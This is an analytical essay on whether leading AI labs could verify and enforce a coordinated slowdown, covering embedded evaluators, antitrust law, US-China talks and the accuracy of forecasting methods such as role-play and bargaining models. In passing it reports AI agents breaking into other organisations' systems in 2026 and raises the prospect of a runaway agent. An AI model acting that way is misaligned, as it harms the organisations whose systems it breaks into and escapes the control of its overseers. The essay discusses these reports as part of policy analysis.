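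Specialists quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* had mixed reactions to the arrangement. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. Another specialist called it the best news he had seen all week. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the strongest argument for having evaluators inside. Testing a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells evaluations, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound.

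The chance that evaluators catch a breach, q, depends on what the labs promise. If they agreed not to start a training run above a certain size, q would probably be high, because such a run is hard to hide. A limit on how far AI may automate AI research would be much harder to check. The same agents run on the same chips whether fixing a billing system or designing the next model, and somebody would have to judge how much of the lab's progress was due to them. Yet automated research is what the letter's signatories and Amodei most want to be able to slow down.

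METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is the closest thing they have to a shared inspector. But Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR staff who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. OpenAI would therefore probably learn of a breach at Anthropic only when METR published its findings, and by then a two-month training run might be over.

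### Who could punish

A company that breaks the accord loses only some of its reputation. Labs could sign a contract with penalties, but American competition law makes this risky. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds outright, such as agreements to limit output. A joint pause could be one of these, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

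Even a court that agreed to weigh the benefits might not count safety among them. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A lab that lost such a case would owe three times the damage it caused. State attorneys general could sue even if federal officials decided not to.

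The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated Pausing* that a developer should pause some of its work if its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers should be told and pause similar work until the danger is under control. Felstead thinks the scheme would carry little risk if each lab decided for itself, because there would be no agreement to challenge. It would carry more if each lab signed a separate contract with a shared auditor, and the most if the labs signed a formal agreement with one another. The features that would keep labs to a pause, such as notification, verification and penalties, are also the best evidence of an unlawful agreement.

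In the game, this makes a joint pause less valuable. If the labs expect lawsuits to reduce each lab's payoff by 1 on average, pausing together is worth 2 instead of 3, and the expected penalty needed to keep both labs from breaking the pause rises from 1 to 2. In the version with shared danger, pausing would then never be better than continuing, even for a lab that was certain its rival would pause.

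Officials could remove much of this risk. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors. They could use it to specify when they would tolerate a safety pause. A statute that ordered labs to stop at certain thresholds would work better, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. It would also apply to each lab regardless of what its rivals did. Amodei's November essay outlines roughly this kind of legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Such a law would face the same Senate and president as any other federal safety law.

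The government can already punish a lab by keeping its models off the market. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials' concerns then forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Losing a leading product for several weeks is a far larger penalty than any fine under California's law. But both cases involved finished or nearly finished models, and officials would use this power to enforce a slowdown only if the president wanted one.

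### Investors and computing contracts

OpenAI and Anthropic have both filed confidentially for stock market listings. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* includes Anthropic's filing among the commercial pressures it describes. A company about to sell shares probably has more to gain from releasing a new model while its rivals pause, and more to lose from pausing while they release theirs. A listing might help verification slightly, because listed companies have to publish accounts that show roughly how much they spend on computing.

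Investors also make the government less likely to enforce a slowdown. Axios estimates that about 40% of the stock market's value depends on expectations about AI. A joint pause might lower the value of chipmakers, cloud providers and labs on the same day, and few presidents would want to be responsible for that.

Labs also commit years in advance to buy computing power, as OpenAI has with Microsoft, and owe the money whether or not they train anything. These contracts make pausing more expensive, whether a lab pauses alone or with others, but perhaps by less than the amount owed. A lab can often use idle training chips to serve customers, and one that has been turning customers away might even earn more for a few months. The cost would be highest for a lab with few customers, which would have little other use for the chips.

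### A safety agreement or a cartel?

The first version of the game also describes a price cartel. Members do best if everyone limits sales, but each is tempted to sell more, so they need a way to catch and punish cheating. Nobody can tell from the payoffs whether competitors who want to slow down together are protecting the public or their profits.

Critics who see commercial motives in the call for a slowdown can cite Amodei himself, who wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Alberto thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. If so, a general slowdown would preserve their lead. He adds that some readers saw the essay as marketing before Anthropic's listing. Fortune (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting "a DMV for AI",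 a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. The labs' attempts to control what evaluators publish also fit the critics' view.

However, some of the letter's signatories work for labs that are behind and would gain little from a slowdown that kept the labs in their current ranking. They include Schulman and, according to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic also let in evaluators whose findings it can't veto, which a company interested only in appearing safe would have avoided. Amodei replied to his critics that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down the frontier companies themselves, and that the effect of regulation depends on its content.

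He is right about the last point, which suggests judging a proposal by which labs it would help rather than by its backers' motives. A limit on how fast the most capable models may improve would hurt the leading labs by letting smaller ones catch up, whereas a costly approval process for every developer would help the leaders by keeping smaller labs out. The speed limits in Amodei's outline look more like the first kind, but the outline isn't a bill. If Anthropic lobbies for wording that burdens its smaller competitors and exempts itself, the critics will have much better evidence than they have now.

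### Does an American slowdown help without China?

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents, with the next exchange due by November (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to share their methods for testing models before release, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

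The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, while China's state news agency reported that Xi had proposed working together to keep AI under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports promises of closer cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. The leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

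None of these measures limits the pace of development. The incident channel could prevent one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it wouldn't show either government whether the other's labs had slowed down. It would also depend on each government reporting its own companies' failures, which even the companies may be slow to notice.

American labs often give China as the reason they can't slow down, but in Shenzhen Trump spoke against global rules on AI while Xi called for coordination on safety, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. Xi gives up little by taking this position, since the country that is behind gains if the one ahead slows down. Chinese state media were hostile to Anthropic co-founder Amodei's plan for pacing AI development. The Global Times, a party newspaper, called it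 an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". This criticism had some basis, since Amodei had combined his call for cooperation with support for tighter limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months. This suggests that American labs slowing down alone could delay their progress by only about seven months before losing their lead. If they worked at half their normal speed while Chinese labs continued at full speed, the Chinese labs would catch up after 14 months, and the American labs would be seven months behind where they would otherwise have been. At three-quarters speed, the Chinese labs would need 28 months to catch up, but the delay would again be seven months. Amodei wants a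 delay of a year or two, so he needs China to slow down as well, or a larger lead. This explains why he wants both talks with Beijing and strict chip controls, although the controls make the talks harder.

The calculation probably makes an American slowdown look worse than it would be, because Chinese labs would have less to copy if American progress slowed. But some American labs and officials fear that China's open models are already closing the gap, and a four-month lead would give the United States only four months in which to slow down.

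Even a slowdown of a few months could be useful. The agents known to have broken into other organisations' systems in 2026 belonged to American labs, so slowing those labs would reduce the most immediate danger whatever China did. OpenAI made useful repairs during its short pause in September and could make many more in seven months, but it would have to believe that Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI were using the time the same way.

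## How well people predict what powerful actors will do

A lab deciding whether to slow down has to predict what its rivals will do, and a campaigner choosing between lobbying a board and lobbying a legislature has to predict how each will respond. A map of actors and levers is supposed to improve these predictions, but nobody appears to have tested whether forecasts that use one are more accurate than simple guesses about the same AI decisions. The closest evidence comes from experiments on older conflicts. People who thought about what each side would do were right only slightly more often than chance, while students who acted out the conflict were right about twice as often.

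### Green's experiments

In the late 1990s, New Zealand was splitting up its state electricity generator, and executives at Contact Energy, a new private competitor, role-played the companies in the coming market. They ignored the result because it contradicted their beliefs about how the market would work. One manager later said the exercise had "already foretold the future". *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) tells this story and then tests whether role-play works in general. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) adds more cases.

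Each participant read a short description of a real conflict and picked the most likely decision from a list of three to six. Green disguised names and other details so that people couldn't answer from memory. Syria, which came close to war with Iraq in 1975 over a dam on the Euphrates, became "Midistan". Green excluded answers from people who identified the real conflict.

Some students used only their own judgement. Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, received the same material by email. Other students acted out the conflict in groups, usually for up to an hour, with each student playing one of the people involved. Each group's decision counted as its forecast.

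| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' protest over state support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players' pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telephone company takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Investment in new steel plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
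| An employee's pay grievance | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria's water dispute | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' strike | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

These results surprised people. Beforehand, 77 academics, students, police educators and others had guessed how often each method would be right, and their median guesses were 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-play. Role-play did even better when Green used the most common answer among the groups that acted out each conflict. That answer was right for seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common answer was right for three.

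Game theorists with more than five years' experience were no more accurate than newer ones. Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* found that experts who relied on their own judgement did little better than novices, and neither group did much better than guessing.

In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2009) asked people to predict how conflicts would turn out by imagining each side's point of view, without acting anything out. Naval postgraduate students were right 31% of the time and less experienced students 33%, when chance would have given 28%. Groups who acted out the roles were right 60% of the time. This should worry strategists, because a researcher who works out alone what each actor wants is doing something close to role thinking. Role thinking may fail partly because each side reacts to what the other has just done, and one person can't follow a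 long series of such reactions in their head.

However, participants in these experiments all worked from the same short description, so they couldn't discover a neglected clause in a charter or learn that a legislature hadn't overridden a governor in forty years. Finding such facts is much of the work of mapping actors, so the experiments don't show that mapping is useless. They suggest that a researcher should use the map to write the role descriptions and then have several groups act them out. Green estimated that ten role-plays with students, including a week to write the description, would cost about as much as 50 hours of an expert's time.

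### Objections to the experiments

Eight conflicts are a small sample, however many people forecast each one. If role-play and game theorists were equally accurate, the chance of role-play doing better in all eight would be 1/2⁸, or about 0.4%, so luck is an unlikely explanation for these results. But the eight may not resemble other conflicts, and Green admits that he may have favoured ones with readily available information.

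The selection of cases also changed after the first results. The 2002 study included a sixth case, in which a drug company's board had to decide what to do about a product. Game theorists predicted the decision correctly 84% of the time and role-players 76%. Across all six conflicts, game theorists averaged 37% and role-players 64%. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, removed the drug case because it involved no interaction between opposing parties, and the game theorists' average fell to 28%. His reason was sensible, and he had already written that role-play suits conflicts in which people interact, but the drug case was the only one in which game theorists had been more accurate than role-players.

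Armstrong wasn't a neutral judge. He and his colleagues had collected the earlier data on four of the six conflicts. He also wrote that he expected reviewers to reject the paper, so he got the journal editor's permission to promise Green acceptance if Green answered the reviewers' substantive concerns reasonably.

It is also doubtful whether Green tested game theory. He wrote to 558 people and got predictions from 21. Few of the 21 seem to have built a formal model. Economics students rated the game theorists' explanations 2.2 out of 10 on average for applying game theory. Six people declined because they thought game theory was the wrong tool, and one game theorist told Green that predicting individual conflicts is "not what game theory is good at". The study is better evidence about game theorists' quick opinions than about careful modelling.

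Another weakness is that researchers wrote the lists of options for six of the eight conflicts after they knew the outcome, whereas a real forecaster has to think of the options first. Even so, when Green asked five people to compare the options with what had happened, for three conflicts most of them thought that no option matched completely. When he scored the forecasts by how useful they would have been, role-play still did best, with 6.6 out of 10 against 4.3 for the game theorists and 4.1 for random choice.

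The experiments are good evidence for using role-play to predict the outcome of disputes among a few parties who meet and bargain. They provide less evidence about a decision that takes two years and involves a legislature, a dozen companies and a foreign government. Researchers would also find it nearly impossible to disguise famous AI cases, so they would have to run role-plays on decisions that nobody has made yet.

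### Bueno de Mesquita's bargaining model

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, an American political scientist, claims far better results from a formal model. In its basic form, the model uses three numbers for each actor: its position on a scale of possible outcomes, its power to influence the outcome, and how important the issue is to it. Experts on the subject usually supply these numbers. A map of actors contains similar information, so the model's record is relevant to strategists.

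Suppose three actors disagree about how many weeks of outside testing an AI model needs before release.

| Actor | Position | Power | Importance | Power × importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | 2 weeks | 60 | 0.9 | 54 |
| Regulator | 12 weeks | 80 | 0.5 | 40 |
| Campaign group | 26 weeks | 10 | 1.0 | 10 |

The last column is each actor's weight. A simple forecast is the weighted median, the position at which the running total of weights passes half of the whole. The lab has 54 of the 104 units, so the forecast is its position, two weeks. If a scandal raises the issue's importance to the regulator from 0.5 to 0.9, the regulator's weight rises to 72 and the median moves to 12 weeks. The forecast can therefore depend heavily on one expert's estimate of one number. Bueno de Mesquita's model also simulates rounds of bargaining, in which actors press one another to move and sometimes give way.

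The most quoted accuracy figure for Bueno de Mesquita's model is 90%. It comes from Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst quoted in a Hoover Institution article. The agency compared the model with its own analysts on scores of issues, recording the forecasts before the events. Science News' *Mathematical Fortune-Telling* reports that Feder used the model more than a thousand times, and that it was always right when it disagreed with the experts. A magazine profile quoted in *The New Nostradamus* reports that Bueno de Mesquita himself made more than 2,000 predictions, and mentions a separate test on 21 European Community decisions.

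Recording forecasts in advance is a strength, but a 90% accuracy rate means little unless we know how hard the questions were. If experts would have been right 85% of the time without the model, it added five percentage points. Outsiders can't easily check this, because part of the CIA record is still classified and the main witness was an enthusiastic user. Most of the published examples are successes, such as the forecast of who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran. At 90% accuracy, 2,000 predictions would include about 200 failures, and readers would need to see those too.

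It is also unclear how much the bargaining simulation contributes to the accuracy of the predictions. A fair test would compare it with the weighted median or average of the same experts' numbers. *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) reports that a newer version beat several alternatives in most tests on European Union data. But one of its critical inputs varied in only nine cases, so the data could barely test that part of the model.

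In *Fox-Hedging or Knowing*, Bueno de Mesquita (2011) defended theory-based forecasting against Dan Gardner and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who prefer forecasters that combine many small ideas. He pointed to a prediction about the 2011 uprising in Egypt, made with a different model and, he said, without deep knowledge of the country. One correct prediction is weak evidence for a method, but his general point is fair, because a model makes its assumptions explicit and others can find the number that caused a mistake.

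Feder's 90% accuracy rate and the 31% that Green's game theorists got don't necessarily conflict. The CIA's questions may have been easier, and its experts had studied the actors for years, while Green's volunteers spent about 40 minutes on each case. Nobody seems to have run the bargaining model on Green's conflicts, which would be the obvious way to compare the two methods.

### Intelligence Rising

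Role-play about AI already exists, though for a different purpose. In Intelligence Rising, a strategy game that researchers first developed in 2018, teams play governments and AI companies over several rounds, each covering a few years. They choose policies, make deals, and invest in research that unlocks more powerful AI, while facilitators decide how the world responds.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws on 43 games played over four years. Races between teams often made the game world less stable. Players frequently negotiated international agreements, but these proved fragile. Cybersecurity was very important, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

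These patterns are suggestive, but they come from a structured interview with the game's three senior facilitators, not from a count of what happened in each game. The designers also decided in advance which technologies exist, what they depend on and how dangerous they are. If the rules reward whoever gets to advanced AI first, players will probably race, and their racing would show that they understood the rules. One of the game's two stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and a game in which nothing went wrong would partly defeat that purpose.

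Green's role-plays could be scored because they dealt with a narrow question whose answer was known. Intelligence Rising explores a decade that hasn't happened, so nobody can score it yet. It can still help a strategist notice an option or a reaction that nobody had listed. To test its predictive value, the facilitators could run twenty games that start from the present, record how often players reach a particular agreement within a year, and publish that share as a forecast.

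### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superhuman. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's first year with events. The group estimates that progress on the scenario's numerical measures ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario placed in 2027, would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

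The scenario mostly predicted faster technological progress than occurred. It predicted that AI would solve 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The group judged that the scenario was broadly right to describe AI agents as impressive but unreliable.

The scenario's predictions about companies varied in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. The scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the group estimated the real lead at zero to two months. This error would lead a forecaster to overestimate how long the leader could pause without losing its lead.

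Revenue, valuation and leads result from what many people do, not from a decision by a particular board or official, so the grading tests few predictions about actors' choices. It barely covers governments, which mostly enter the scenario in 2026. In the scenario, China starts to centralise its AI research in mid-2026, and the Pentagon begins to contract directly with the leading lab late that year. The Pentagon had actually signed an agreement with Anthropic by July 2025, so the scenario starts the relationship too late. It also doesn't include the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the terms.

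The group graded its own predictions, and the result depends on its method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, so the group first averaged within categories. Without that step, the average pace would have been 75% and the median 84%. The group published both versions and the underlying spreadsheet. The verbal predictions are harder to check. One reader complained that the scenario described the leading lab as updating its models "frequently" without defining the word. Another, commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, objected that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong.

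The group became less confident of rapid progress during 2025, then regained some of that confidence. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecast dates for AI automating coding slightly earlier.

### Other scored forecasts

Most public scoring of AI forecasts concerns technology. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey whose respondents expected a top SWE-bench Verified score of 88% by December. The actual score was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. *Situational Awareness* (2026) grades former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's widely read 2024 essay of the same name. It rates three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as open or too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fade, and its failure weakens the essay's argument about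 keeping a lead over China. The assessment also specifies what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder to change the criteria later.

The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, comes closest to a public record of forecasts about AI policy. It has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018, some of them about geopolitics, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is 48% correct, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. This success rate is hard to interpret because the forecasts don't include probabilities. It would be excellent if most people had given the events a one-in-five chance, but poor if most people had expected them.

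Vague wording can make a forecast hard to grade. The State of AI Report predicted for 2026 that opposition to data centres would sway "certain" elections, and graded this as partly right. The prediction could hardly have been completely wrong, because it didn't name an election or say how to measure the effect.

### Common errors

Forecasters often treat an organisation as if it had one mind, which can mislead them. In one of Green's cases, taken from a documentary about British Steel, managers with conflicting interests had to decide whether to buy expensive new steel plants. Most of the game theorists predicted that the company would buy none, but 59% of the role-play groups correctly predicted that it would buy two. Each group had ten students playing different managers, so their forecasts reflected rivalry inside the company. Someone who treated OpenAI as a single actor before its board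 dismissed Sam Altman would have missed the same kind of conflict.

Private information also limits prediction, because careful reasoning can't replace a fact that outsiders don't have. Suppose that a lab delays a release 70% of the time if a secret test goes badly and 5% of the time otherwise, and that one test in five goes badly. An outsider's best estimate of a delay is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 18%. An employee who has seen the result would estimate 70% or 5%, depending on the result. The outsider's estimate is right given what they know, but they should publish the two conditional estimates as well.

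Hindsight makes past decisions look easier to predict than they were. Once people know that Governor Newsom vetoed one AI safety bill and signed the next, his reasons seem obvious, and they forget that they could have explained the opposite result equally well. Anyone can now write an account of Altman's dismissal that makes his return look likely, so only a forecast recorded before the event is good evidence of skill.

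### What a scorable forecast looks like

A forecaster who writes that "OpenAI will come under pressure to pause" can claim success whatever happens. A version that someone could score might read: "If OpenAI's shares are trading publicly by 30 June 2027, there is a 15% chance that it will pause all training of its most capable model for at least 14 consecutive days between 1 July and 31 December 2027." The forecast also needs a rule for what counts as evidence of a pause, because a lab can pause in secret. The forecaster might count only pauses that OpenAI or a named news agency reports by 31 January 2028, and should name someone with no stake in the result to settle disputes.

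The usual measure for such forecasts is the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Saying 90% earns 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes are expensive.

A low score alone doesn't show skill. Suppose that one of ten AI bills becomes law. Someone who knows only that about a tenth of such bills pass would give each a 10% chance and score 0.09. A researcher who maps the veto players and gives the successful bill 60% and the others 5% each scores about 0.018. The improvement over 0.09 comes from the map. A fair comparison also requires forecasters to have the same information. In the example of the secret test, the outsider's expected score is about 0.15 and the employee's is 0.08, even though both reason perfectly.

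Learning whether maps help would take many forecasts. If maps raised the share of correct answers from 31% to 45%, and researchers tested each method on a separate set of decisions, they would need about 185 decisions per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing both methods on the same decisions would probably reduce that number. Small decisions, such as whether a committee votes on a bill by a set date, happen often enough to provide a large enough sample within a few years, but boards dismiss the heads of leading AI labs too rarely to do so.
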